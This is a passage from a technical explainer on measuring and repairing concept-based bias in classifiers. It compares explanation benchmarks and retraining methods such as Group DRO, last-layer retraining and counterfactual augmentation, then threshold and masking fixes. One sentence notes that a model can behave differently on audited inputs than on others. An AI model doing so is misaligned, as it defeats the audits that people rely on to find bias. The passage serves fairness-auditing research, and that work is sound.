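| CausaLM (retrains the network to ignore the concept) | yes | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| ConceptSHAP (divides the prediction among concepts) | yes | 1.24 | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| Random guess | no | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

Abraham and colleagues included matching only as a simple baseline, but it beat most of the published methods. Access to the network did not help much. INLP had the lowest direction error by a small margin, but it greatly misjudged the size of the effects.

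Even the best method's overall error, 0.78, is poor, because a method that reported no effect for every edit would have an overall error of roughly 0.85. This estimate is based on TCAV's results. TCAV's estimates were unrelated to the true direction, and its overall error is almost the same as its size error, which suggests that its estimates were close to zero.

No method could have reached zero error, because two people may make the same edit differently. The benchmark includes 176 pairs of edits with the same original review and goal. In most pairs, the two versions' ratings differed by no more than one star.

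### Learning from edited examples

None of the methods in the table had learned from edited reviews. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) trained a surrogate on them. In the simpler of its two versions, the surrogate receives the original review and a code for the change, such as "food becomes negative", and learns to predict the classifier's output for the edited review. After training, it no longer needs the edited review.

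For a classifier based on the language model BERT, the best earlier method had an overall error of 0.74. The surrogate's error was 0.45 when trained on about 20,000 pairs that included human edits, and 0.63 when trained on pairs of existing reviews that differed in one concept. Giving the regression method the human edits reduced its error only to 0.73. The improvement therefore seems to come from training on how the classifier's output changes, not just from more text.

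An outside auditor would find this hard to copy, because Wu and colleagues started each surrogate from the classifier's own weights and few auditors have thousands of human edits. Having a language model rewrite the text is easier and, as described earlier, was clearly more accurate than matching on this benchmark.

Gat and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer edited inputs. They call an explanation *order-faithful* if it scores one concept change higher than another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. They prove that any method that uses only observed data can fail this test. To do so, they construct two situations that produce the same observed data, but a hidden common cause in one of them reverses the order of the two effects. The method gives the same answer in both situations, so it must be wrong in one.

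Counterfactual methods pass the test in every situation, according to the same theorem. But the proof assumes that the edited inputs produce the right output on average, and a language model's edits may not do so.

### A harder test for edited text

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that doesn't depend on human editors. The researchers wrote three structural causal models, each with at least eight concepts, for interviews with nurses, medical forum posts and personal statements from job applicants. GPT-4o turned each set of concept values into a text of about 300 words, using a template and a made-up author. To produce a counterfactual text, the researchers changed one concept, recalculated everything that depends on it, and had GPT-4o write a new text with the same template and author. GPT-4o wrote without random variation, so the causal model determined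 every difference between the two texts.

They tested explanations of five language models. The table gives each method's error, averaged over the three distances used in CEBaB, and the share of pairs of changes it ordered correctly.

| Method | Error | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general similarity of the texts | 0.49 | 0.65 |
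| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Rewriting was the best method on the restaurant reviews but the worst on the new benchmark, where its ordering was no better than guessing. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on the restaurant reviews because they imitate human editors, who also wrote the reference answers. In the new benchmark, the reference answers come from the causal model.

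The new benchmark may also favour matching, because the matched texts came from the same causal model and the same writer as the reference answers. The language model that rewrote a text could let mediators change but had no access to the invented equations that determine how much. An auditor who measures a direct effect would not have this problem, because every other concept is held fixed. Even so, rewriting that was accurate for short reviews may not be accurate for long texts with many related concepts.

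Toker and colleagues also asked which three concepts affected each model most. For GPT-4o's assessments of job applicants, the correct answer was work experience, education and race. Instead of race, the best matching method named age, and rewriting named socioeconomic status. In the causal model, changing race may also change qualifications, so race's effect on the assessments doesn't prove that GPT-4o discriminated, but an auditor would want to investigate it.

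### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the planted-bias tests and both text benchmarks, the researchers told each method which concepts to examine. In a real audit, the shortcut may be something nobody has thought of.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted artificial signals in image datasets and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They tested three kinds of explanation, which highlight important parts of the input, measure the influence of concepts inside the network, or rank the training examples behind a prediction. All three were ineffective at detecting the signal when the user did not know what it was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The highlighting methods also wrongly flagged models that did not rely on any planted signal.

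*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to test whether explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues that some explanations may be effective after all. How well explanations appear to work may therefore depend partly on how they are scored.

Causal explanations also miss biases. For example, they can't show the effect of background blur if blur isn't in the vocabulary. Automatic discovery and language-model suggestions make such omissions less likely but don't rule them out.

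However, once an auditor has thought of blur, a causal test is easy, because software can blur the background of every photograph without a trained generator. It makes sense to test simple properties such as blur, brightness, rotation and image compression in every audit of an image classifier, even if nobody suspects them of causing bias.

### Suspicious explanations of a balanced classifier

Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, looked more closely at false alarms. They trained five networks to distinguish doctors from nurses. In the most skewed training sets, all the doctors were men and all the nurses women, or the reverse. They then tried to detect the bias in two ways.

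Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a decision. The researchers inspected 200 highlighted images per network and counted those that focused on the face, hair or other signs of gender. For TCAV, they took the difference between the scores for "man" and "woman". The accuracy gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between men and women, averaged over the two occupations.

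| Men among the doctors, women among the nurses | Accuracy gap (points) | Images with a suspicious highlight | Difference in TCAV scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 19% | 44.0 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 20% | 37.5 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 16% | 6.5 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 18% | 32.5 |
| 0% | 25.9 | 19% | 34.5 |

(The paper lists a gap of 2.0 for the balanced network, but its accuracy figures for the four groups give 4.0.)

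Grad-CAM flagged 32 images for the balanced network and 38 for each of the most skewed ones. With 200 images per network, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. TCAV distinguished the balanced network from the others, but it couldn't show how severe the bias was, since its score was higher for the network with a gap of 3.7 points than for the one with a gap of 25.9.

People also had to interpret the highlights. Tong and Kagal counted a hijab as a sign of gender, but not a surgical cap, because both men and women wear surgical caps. Inspecting a highlighted image took about as much work as labelling the person's gender, and an auditor with gender labels can directly compare the classifier's accuracy for men and women. Tong and Kagal conclude that explanations were not significantly more efficient than such an audit.

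These false alarms are a weaker objection to causal methods. Tong and Kagal point out that a highlighted face doesn't mean a different face would have changed the decision. A causal audit tests whether it would have, so if the classifier ignores gender and the edits change only gender, the measured effect will be close to zero.

The example photographs for "man" and "woman" showed mostly white people, so the TCAV scores partly measured race. A generator that changes two concepts together causes the same kind of error in a causal audit.

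### Checks when the true effect is unknown

An auditor who can't plant a bias can still include concepts for which the answer is predictable. Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) did this in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, when they used TCAV to study a classifier of toxic comments. As expected, swear words scored 0.88 for "toxic", and a random collection of tweets, which should not form a meaningful concept, scored 0. Very negative descriptions of people scored 0.87, while neutral and positive ones scored 0.

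Direct edits to one example agreed with this. The classifier gave "I saw these people" a probability of 0.01 of being toxic. Adding "They are terrible" raised it to 0.56, but adding "They are wonderful" left it at 0.01. When the descriptions named a particular group instead of "they", neutral or even positive words affected some toxicity scores. Nejadgholi and colleagues found this even though the classifier's developers had already trained it to reduce bias in its outputs.

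Passing such checks doesn't rule out errors caused by correlated concepts, which was also true of the similar tests of image generators described earlier. A better check uses a concept that correlates with the label but that the classifier is known to ignore. An auditor usually has to train a stand-in classifier for this on data with a planted correlation, then confirm by exact edits that the stand-in ignores the concept.

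Popoola and Sheppard, who surveyed over 300 publications, argue that no explanation produced after training can certify that a model's reasoning is fair. One of their reasons is that this fairness concerns what would happen under an intervention, which can't be inferred from observed data without causal assumptions. This objection is strong against explanations based on correlations and weaker against audits that edit inputs, although those audits still depend on the causal graph and the quality of the edits. A model can also behave differently on audited inputs than on others, and accuracy on a benchmark doesn't rule this out.

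### Weighing false alarms against misses

A false alarm wastes time and may lead a developer to try to fix something that was never wrong, but an auditor can usually discover it by retesting the concept with different edits or real pairs. A miss is harder to correct because nobody retests a concept that the audit has cleared. The first round of an audit should therefore tolerate more false alarms than the final report.

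Suppose that 4 of 40 concepts affect a classifier. A quick screening method detects 90% of real effects but also flags 20% of the concepts with no effect. On average, it will flag 3.6 concepts correctly and 7.2 incorrectly. Two thirds of the flags are wrong, but the auditor now has about 11 concepts to test carefully instead of 40. A stricter method that flagged only 2% of the concepts with no effect but detected half of the real effects would shorten the list to about 3 concepts and miss 2 of the 4 real effects.

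The screening method and the method that confirms its results should also tend to make different errors. Conditioning followed by careful edits, which an earlier section recommended, fits because conditioning mostly raised false alarms in the planted-bias tests, while the worst errors of the edits were missed biases. If the two methods disagree about a protected attribute, the auditor should test it with real pairs or human edits before clearing the classifier.

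## Repairing the classifier by retraining

Once someone has judged an effect unacceptable, the developer can retrain the classifier to weaken it. An outside auditor can't, because retraining changes the black box's learned parameters. But the developer can use the audit's concept labels to decide which groups of training inputs to balance, and its edited inputs as extra training examples. The developer can also use examples with and without the concept to find the network's internal response to it, and then penalise that response.

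The right change depends on the source of the bias.

| Source | Change to the training |
|---|---|
| Shortcut from skewed data | Balance the groups, add edited inputs, or penalise the response to the shortcut |
| Use of the protected attribute | Train on pairs of inputs that differ only in the attribute |
| Mediator or proxy | Train on pairs that differ in the mediator or proxy, and allow any difference that is justified |
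| Too little data on a group | Collect more examples, or give the existing ones more weight |
| Biased labels | Get better labels before retraining |
| Artefact of the explanation | None, because the classifier doesn't have the bias |

### Balancing the groups

The simplest way to repair a shortcut is to break the link between the concept and the label in the training data. The developer first groups the training inputs by label and concept. For a mole classifier that relies on rulers, the groups are malignant moles with a ruler, malignant moles without one, benign moles with a ruler and benign moles without one. *Reweighting* then makes every group count equally in training, either by weighting the examples or by drawing from each group equally often.

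*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset called Waterbirds to test such repairs. It consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, a network classified 97.0% of test images correctly on average, but only 63.7% in the group where it did worst. This second figure, the *worst-group accuracy*, is low when a classifier relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer in the small groups.

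The largest group has 3,498 images, so reweighting makes each image of a waterbird on land count about 62 times as much as an image from the largest group. The background then predicts the type of bird no better than chance. Reweighting raised the worst-group accuracy to 88.0%.

Reweighting can also reduce worst-group accuracy. In a task where the network classified whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" were a shortcut for "contradicts". Reweighting lowered the worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because training focused on the rarest group at the expense of the others.

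The developer can instead discard examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. For Waterbirds, this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the data.

Balancing works only for concepts that the developer has labelled, and each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number of groups. Balancing also removes useful information if the concept is actually relevant to the label, as age is for many diseases.

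### Training for the worst group

Reweighting fixes the weights in advance, but a small group may be easy to classify and a large one hard. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) adjusts the weights to the network's mistakes. Its goal is to find the network parameters θ that minimise

max over groups g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives a lower probability to the correct label. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues repeats these steps:

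1. Measure the loss on examples from the groups.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η controls the speed of the adjustment, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Update the network, with each example counting in proportion to its group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 1.1. With η = 1, the weights become about 0.27 and 0.73, so the next update mostly improves the second group.

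Group DRO fails if the network can memorise its training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training portraits show blond men. When they trained to the end, the network classified all training portraits correctly, including those of blond men, so Group DRO had nothing left to improve. The worst-group accuracy on new portraits was 41.1%, the same as for ordinary training.

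They solved this by preventing memorisation. A strong penalty on large network weights raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, and stopping training early raised it to 88.3%. Neither measure helped ordinary training, which reached a worst-group accuracy of only 37.8% with the penalty and 25.0% with early stopping.

Small groups are still easier to memorise than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the largest group. On Waterbirds, the added term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

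Group DRO is suitable when the classifier relies on a shortcut or when a group has too little data. It requires a concept label for every training example, but not for inputs at deployment.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the right features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a network trained on images of birds that always appeared on the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test images with mixed backgrounds, but 94% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain gray. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer, which combines the features into a decision, gave too much weight to the background.

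Their repair, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), has two stages:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Discard the last layer and train a new one on a small set with equally many examples from every group. Keep all the other layers as they are.

The small set should consist of examples the network hasn't seen. The second stage takes minutes, and only the small set needs concept labels.

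The table compares worst-group accuracies in per cent. The reweighting figures come from Sagawa and colleagues, and the others from Kirichenko and colleagues, whose ordinary network did better on the birds.

| Training | Birds | Blond hair | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 |
| Reweighting | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Discarding data until the groups are equal | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
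| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |

DFR did about as well as Group DRO with a fraction of the computation. It lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on the bird task and from 95.3% to 91.3% on the blond-hair task. Some loss is normal because the shortcut gives the right answer for most inputs.

DFR can't help if the network never learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with images of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or truck. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, a new last layer could not reliably distinguish cars from trucks. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that a network may also learn a feature in an early layer and lose it before the last one. They trained the new classifier on features from all layers, which improved worst-group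 accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Training on edited inputs

The developer can use the edits from the audit to train the classifier not to rely on a concept. This method, *counterfactual augmentation*, adds an edited copy of each training input, with the concept changed and the label unchanged. For a photograph of a malignant mole with a ruler, the developer adds a copy without the ruler, also labelled malignant. This creates examples for groups that are small or even empty, whereas balancing can only reuse existing examples.

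The auditor's edits determine which effect the training removes. In the earlier hiring example, being a woman had a direct effect of −0.02 and a total effect of −0.10, most of it through career gaps. If the edits change only the signs of sex, training on them removes the direct effect. If they also update career gaps, the classifier has to give the same answer despite the additional gaps, so the training removes the path through career gaps too. A developer who considers that path legitimate should change only the signs of sex.

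Copying the label is wrong if the concept should affect the decision. If a career gap justifies a penalty of 0.05, the developer can instead train the classifier so that its outputs for the two versions differ by 0.05.

### Pale skin and attractiveness

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2022) used the same edited images to audit a classifier and to repair it. The classifier labels the portraits in CelebA as attractive or not attractive.

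They edited the portraits with a system called ImageCFGen, which follows the three steps described earlier for redrawing an image. To train its encoder and generator, they used another network that learns to distinguish real portraits paired with their inferred codes from generated portraits paired with the codes used to produce them. They then improved the encoder separately to make redrawn portraits look more like the originals.

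The 2020 version of *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* describes a test in which 66 people tried to pick the edited portrait from each of ten pairs, where the other portrait had been redrawn without edits. They averaged 5.15 correct answers out of ten, about the same as guessing. So the edits didn't look noticeably worse than the redrawn portraits, but the result doesn't show that only the intended concept had changed.

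For the audit, Dash and colleagues sampled 10,000 test portraits and left out those that already had the concept being tested. They measured bias as the net rate at which the classifier's label flipped between the redrawn and edited versions, counting changes to "attractive" as positive.

| Edit | Labels flipped | Flips to "attractive" | Net flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
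| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brighter image | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

Black hair with pale skin changed about 16.9% of labels to "attractive" and 1.1% to "not attractive". Black hair alone had almost no net effect, so the pale skin probably caused most of the change. Brightening the whole image changed more labels, but equally often in both directions, so the classifier wasn't simply favouring bright images.

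The paper is inconsistent about which way blond hair with pale skin flips the classifier's output. According to the text, 74% of the flips went from attractive to not attractive, but the results table has 73.8% going the other way. The table is probably right, because its net flip rate matches its other figures and the later repair results also start from a positive bias.

Dash and colleagues call a bias significant if it exceeds 0.05, which is a threshold for size rather than a test of whether chance could explain the result. The net flip rate of 0.018 for black hair is below this threshold, but it would be about four standard errors from zero even with only 5,000 portraits.

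To repair the classifier, they continued its training with an additional penalty:

loss = BCE(y_true, f(x)) + λ · MSE(logit(x_r), logit(x_c)).

BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is the standard loss for a wrong or uncertain answer about the real portrait x. A logit is the classifier's score before conversion to a probability. MSE is the mean squared difference between the logits of the redrawn portrait x_r and the edited portrait x_c. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

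For example, suppose a portrait labelled attractive has a logit of 0.4, or a probability of 0.60, in both its real and redrawn versions. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51. If the version with pale skin has a logit of 1.4, the penalty is (1.4 − 0.4)² = 1 when λ = 1. Training can reduce this penalty only by bringing the two logits closer together.

Dash and colleagues set λ to 1 and chose the version with the lowest bias among those with an accuracy above 80%. The bias for black hair with pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, and for brown hair with pale skin from 0.154 to 0.012. The starting values differ slightly from those in the audit. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.6% to 82.3%.

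According to the 2020 version, retraining changed the bias for blond hair with pale skin from 0.077 to −0.041, a smaller bias in the opposite direction. An auditor should therefore check both the sign and the size of an effect after a repair.

The repair worked on the generator's edits, but the classifier may have learned to ignore only this generator's way of drawing pale skin. Testing it with edits from another generator, or with photographs of the same people in different make-up, would help show whether it did. The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret, because the correct answers are people's opinions about who is attractive. If the people who labelled the portraits preferred pale skin, a classifier without that preference would match their labels less often.

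Dash and colleagues call their work an early prototype that is not suitable for deployment, because it depends on an accurate causal graph and the generator may fail in unknown ways. They also found a bias of −0.136 against faces they had made older, but reported no repair for it.

### Penalising the response to a concept

Another penalty acts on the network's internal response to a concept and needs no edited inputs. Dreyer and colleagues proposed this method, called RR-ClArC (Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation), in 2024. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how it works:

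1. Collect examples with and without the concept, all from the same class.
2. Choose a layer of the network and find the direction v that represents the concept there. One good choice is the difference between the layer's average activity on examples with the concept and on examples without it.
3. Continue training with the loss L = L_label + λ(∇f · v)².

L_label is the ordinary loss, and ∇f · v is the rate at which the classifier's output f changes when the layer's activity moves in the direction v. If the output rises at a rate of 0.3, the penalty is 0.09λ. Squaring the rate penalises both increases and decreases. The developer can also apply the penalty only to selected classes.

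The examples must come from one class because the concept and the class are correlated in the training data. Otherwise the direction would partly represent the class, which is probably why TCAV gave colour a high score in a network that did not use it. If the direction also captures some other feature, the penalty will suppress that feature too.

The penalty only covers small changes, so a network could respond little to a slightly more visible ruler but still change its decision when the ruler disappears. After training, the developer should therefore measure the effect of removing the ruler completely.

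RR-ClArC suits a shortcut that the network represents clearly in one layer, such as a watermark or a colour cast. A related method, P-ClArC, removes the shortcut's direction from the network's activations instead of penalising the network's response to it.

### Learning from a teacher's corrections

The methods so far require someone to name the concept. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, avoid this with *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD). It uses the search for the smallest realistic change that flips a decision, together with a teacher who knows the task:

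1. For each training image, a generator searches for a small change that flips the classifier's decision.
2. The teacher judges whether the changed image really belongs to the new class.
3. If it doesn't, the developer adds the image to the training data with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the classifier and repeats the process if necessary.

Suppose a smile classifier relies on a watermark that is usually darker in pictures of smiling people. The search may change the classifier's prediction for a serious face to "smiling" by darkening the watermark. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the image becomes a training example of a serious face with a dark watermark, a combination that was rare in the original training data. The teacher doesn't need to know in advance that the classifier relies on the watermark.

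Bender, Delzer and colleagues decide when to stop by measuring *feedback accuracy*, the share of changed validation images that the teacher accepts as members of the new class. This share should rise as the classifier comes to rely on the right features.

CFKD works even when the shortcut and label always go together in the training data, which leaves some groups empty. Group DRO and DFR can't work in this case because they need examples from every group.

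The repair depends on both the teacher's judgments and the generator. When the teacher accepted or rejected images at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so adding more images was not enough. In a test on tissue images from two hospitals, the classifier's accuracy, averaged over the groups, was 55.3% before the repair. CFKD raised it to 78.7% with the researchers' preferred generator, but with three others the accuracy stayed at 55.3% or fell.

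In most of the experiments, the teacher was another neural network trained on data without the shortcut. A developer with such data could train the classifier on it directly, so these experiments show how well CFKD works with a good teacher, but not with the people available in practice. Bender, Delzer and colleagues tested a human teacher only on synthetic images of squares, where the person's feedback also improved the classifier.

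### A comparison on scarce data

Delzer and Bender compared these methods under difficult conditions. They used five image datasets:

- **Squares:** the brightness of a square determines the class, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- **Smiling:** portraits from CelebA, with the darkness of an added watermark as the shortcut.
- **Blond:** portraits from CelebA, with gender as the shortcut.
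- **Camelyon17:** tissue with or without cancer, with the hospital's colour cast as the shortcut.
- **Follicles:** ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The stage depends on the layers of cells, but the size of the follicle is a natural shortcut.

Each of the first four datasets has two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in one class contain the shortcut and 98% of those in the other don't, so the exceptions in each class form two small groups. In the asymmetric version, half the images in one class contain the shortcut and almost none in the other do, which leaves one small group. Each small group has eight training images and two validation images. The follicle dataset is less skewed, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

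The table gives the *average group accuracy*, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups, for methods that received the correct group labels. CFKD doesn't use group labels.

| Dataset | Before | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
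| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

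CFKD had the highest accuracy on six of the nine. It was the only method that helped much on the Blond portraits, but on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the reason for the drop, because judging whether a changed tissue image is correct takes expert knowledge.

Bender developed CFKD, and Delzer co-authored the 2025 paper about it, so this is not an independent test of the method. The CFKD results for the follicles and the four symmetric datasets are also identical to those in the 2025 paper, so they aren't a second confirmation. DFR's results changed between the papers, from 73.3 to 82.7 for the follicles and from 71.9 to 63.2 for symmetric Camelyon17. An advantage of a few points in a single comparison therefore means little.

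The conditions also put DFR at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen, because setting aside others would have left even fewer for training. With eight images per group, the network usually classified all 32 correctly before the repair, so there was almost no error to learn from. On the follicles, it classified 81.6% of the retraining images correctly before the repair, and DFR gained about ten points. These results fit Kirichenko and colleagues' advice to use new examples, and suggest that DFR is a good first choice when a developer can collect a few hundred of them.

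A developer may not have group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy, a method that maps the important parts of each image and groups similar maps. It worked almost perfectly for the squares, but produced nothing usable for gender. For the symmetric Smiling dataset, only six of the 30 serious faces it put into the group with dark watermarks belonged there. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy on that dataset fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. On the follicles it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the accuracy of the unrepaired classifier. A developer who follows a causal audit has an easier task, because the auditor has already named the concept and people can label it in a thousand images.

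It was also hard to tell which repaired version was best. RR-ClArC has many settings, including the layer and the penalty strength, which ranged from 0.1 to 10 million. Delzer and Bender chose the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. A small group had only two of these images, so each mistake in it lowered that average by 12.5 points. If 100 versions guessed at random on the four images in two small groups, about six would get all four right.

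The audit's edits could help the developer choose between versions of the classifier more reliably. The developer can require a minimum accuracy and then choose the version with the smallest remaining concept effect, as Dash and colleagues did. This doesn't require finding rare examples, but the edits used to choose a version should differ from those used for training.

Delzer and Bender tested only one type of network on two-class image classification, with one shortcut at a time. They describe their results as practical trends rather than a definitive ranking.

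### Why retraining doesn't correct biased labels

All these methods treat the training labels as correct. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with the same qualifications applied for a job, and recruiters accepted 80 of the men but only 50 of the women. If 80 of the women were suitable, 30 of the women's "reject" labels are wrong.

Counterfactual augmentation would add a copy of every application with the other sex and the same label. Of the 200 female versions, 80 + 50 = 130 (65%) would be labelled "accept", as would 130 of the 200 male versions. The new classifier would treat men and women alike, but would accept 65% of each instead of 80%. Penalising the classifier for responding to sex would have a similar result, because it would still learn from the same mixture of right and wrong labels.

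Group DRO could make the bias worse. The wrongly rejected women look like suitable candidates, so a classifier that judges them correctly gets a high loss in the group of rejected women. Group DRO would then give that group more weight and push the classifier to reproduce the recruiters' mistakes. Reweighting and DFR also use the wrong labels. In CFKD, the teacher only judges whether an edit to an application has changed its class. If it hasn't, the application keeps its original label, even if that label was wrong.

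The problem is more basic when the labels measure the wrong thing. The hospital algorithm described earlier predicted costs instead of illness and didn't receive race as an input, so training it to ignore race would have changed nothing. It needed labels that recorded how ill the patients were.

The developer can't use accuracy on the old labels to tell whether such a repair has worked, since a classifier that corrects the recruiters' mistakes will match those labels less often. The developer needs at least a sample of better labels, for example from several recruiters who judge the same applications without seeing any sign of the applicant's sex. If relabelling all the training data is too expensive, retraining only the last layer on this sample may be enough, provided the network has already learned to recognise the relevant qualifications.

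## Repairing decisions without retraining, and checking the repair

Many organisations can't retrain the classifier they use, because another company owns it or retraining costs too much. They can still change what they submit to it and what they do with its output. If they run the classifier on their own computers, they can also change how it processes each input. These repairs act on every new decision, so they have to stay in place as long as the classifier is in use.

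### Hiding the concept

An organisation can remove a concept from the input before the classifier receives it. For example, a lender can delete the applicant's sex from the form, and a clinic can crop a ruler out of a photograph. If every form in the training data had an entry for sex, an empty field may change the output unpredictably, so entering the same value for everyone is safer.

Masking removes only the signals it covers. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five language models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with identical work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%. On 300 of the résumés, the researchers varied the header (name, honorific and pronouns) separately from descriptive words such as "decisive" and "empathetic". The header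 had a detectable effect in four of eight tests, where it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Deleting names and pronouns would have left the rest of that gap in place. The researchers added the descriptive words themselves, so the proportions may differ in real résumés.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports similar leaks for 18 models that screened anonymised résumés. Languages revealed an applicant's ethnicity and hobbies their gender, and the models still favoured some groups. An employer could mask these details too, but some jobs require a particular language.

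### Averaging over counterfactual versions

The organisation can also vary a concept instead of hiding it, by submitting several versions of each input and averaging the scores. In the earlier hiring example, an applicant without a career gap scores 0.60 as a man and 0.58 as a woman. The average is 0.59 whether the applicant is actually a man or a woman, so sex no longer has a direct effect on the score.

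To remove the total effect, the edits must also update career gaps. The average score is then 0.53 for both men and women, halfway between the original 0.58 and 0.48. But the changes to individual scores are hard to defend. If being a woman never removes a gap, a woman without one scores 0.59. A man without one scores only about 0.55, the average of 0.60 as a man and 0.49 as a woman, because the employer would be marking him down for a gap he might have had as a woman.

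Averaging takes at least two queries per decision. It also makes bad edits more harmful, because they now affect real applicants as well as an audit's statistics.

If the classifier returns only yes or no, the two versions may get different answers, and the organisation can refer these cases to a person. In the earlier example where 90 of 1,000 loan decisions flipped, a reviewer would handle 9% of the applications. But people have biases too. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) summarises past experiments in which human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white ones, and disabled applicants 41% fewer than non-disabled ones. The reviewer should therefore receive a masked application where possible, and the audit should also cover the reviewer's decisions.

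### Different thresholds for different groups

An organisation that has the scores and reliable labels can set a separate threshold for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Suppose a lender's records show the following approval rates at two thresholds.

| Group and threshold | Suitable applicants approved | Unsuitable applicants approved |
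|---|---|---|
| Men, 0.50 | 80% | 20% |
| Women, 0.50 | 60% | 10% |
| Women, 0.40 | 80% | 30% |

*Equal opportunity* requires suitable applicants to have the same chance of approval in every group. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.40 achieves this, but the lender then approves 30% of unsuitable women and only 20% of unsuitable men. Equalized odds requires both rates to match, which the lender can achieve with some randomness:

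- For each woman, the lender picks one of the two thresholds by coin toss. This approves 70% of suitable women and 20% of unsuitable ones.
- For one man in six, chosen at random, the lender ignores the score and approves the loan with a probability of 20%. Overall, this approves 5/6 × 80% + 1/6 × 20% = 70% of suitable men and still 20% of unsuitable ones.

The rates now match, partly because the lender makes worse decisions about men. Hardt and colleagues' method searches for the combination that reduces accuracy the least, but it can't avoid this kind of loss when the scores are less informative for one group.

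Separate thresholds also create a new direct effect of sex on the decision. An applicant who scores 0.45 gets the loan as a woman but not as a man, so the repair will show up as bias in an audit that changes only the applicant's sex. In the United States, separate thresholds may also raise a question of disparate treatment. If the labels are biased, the lender will equalise the wrong rates.

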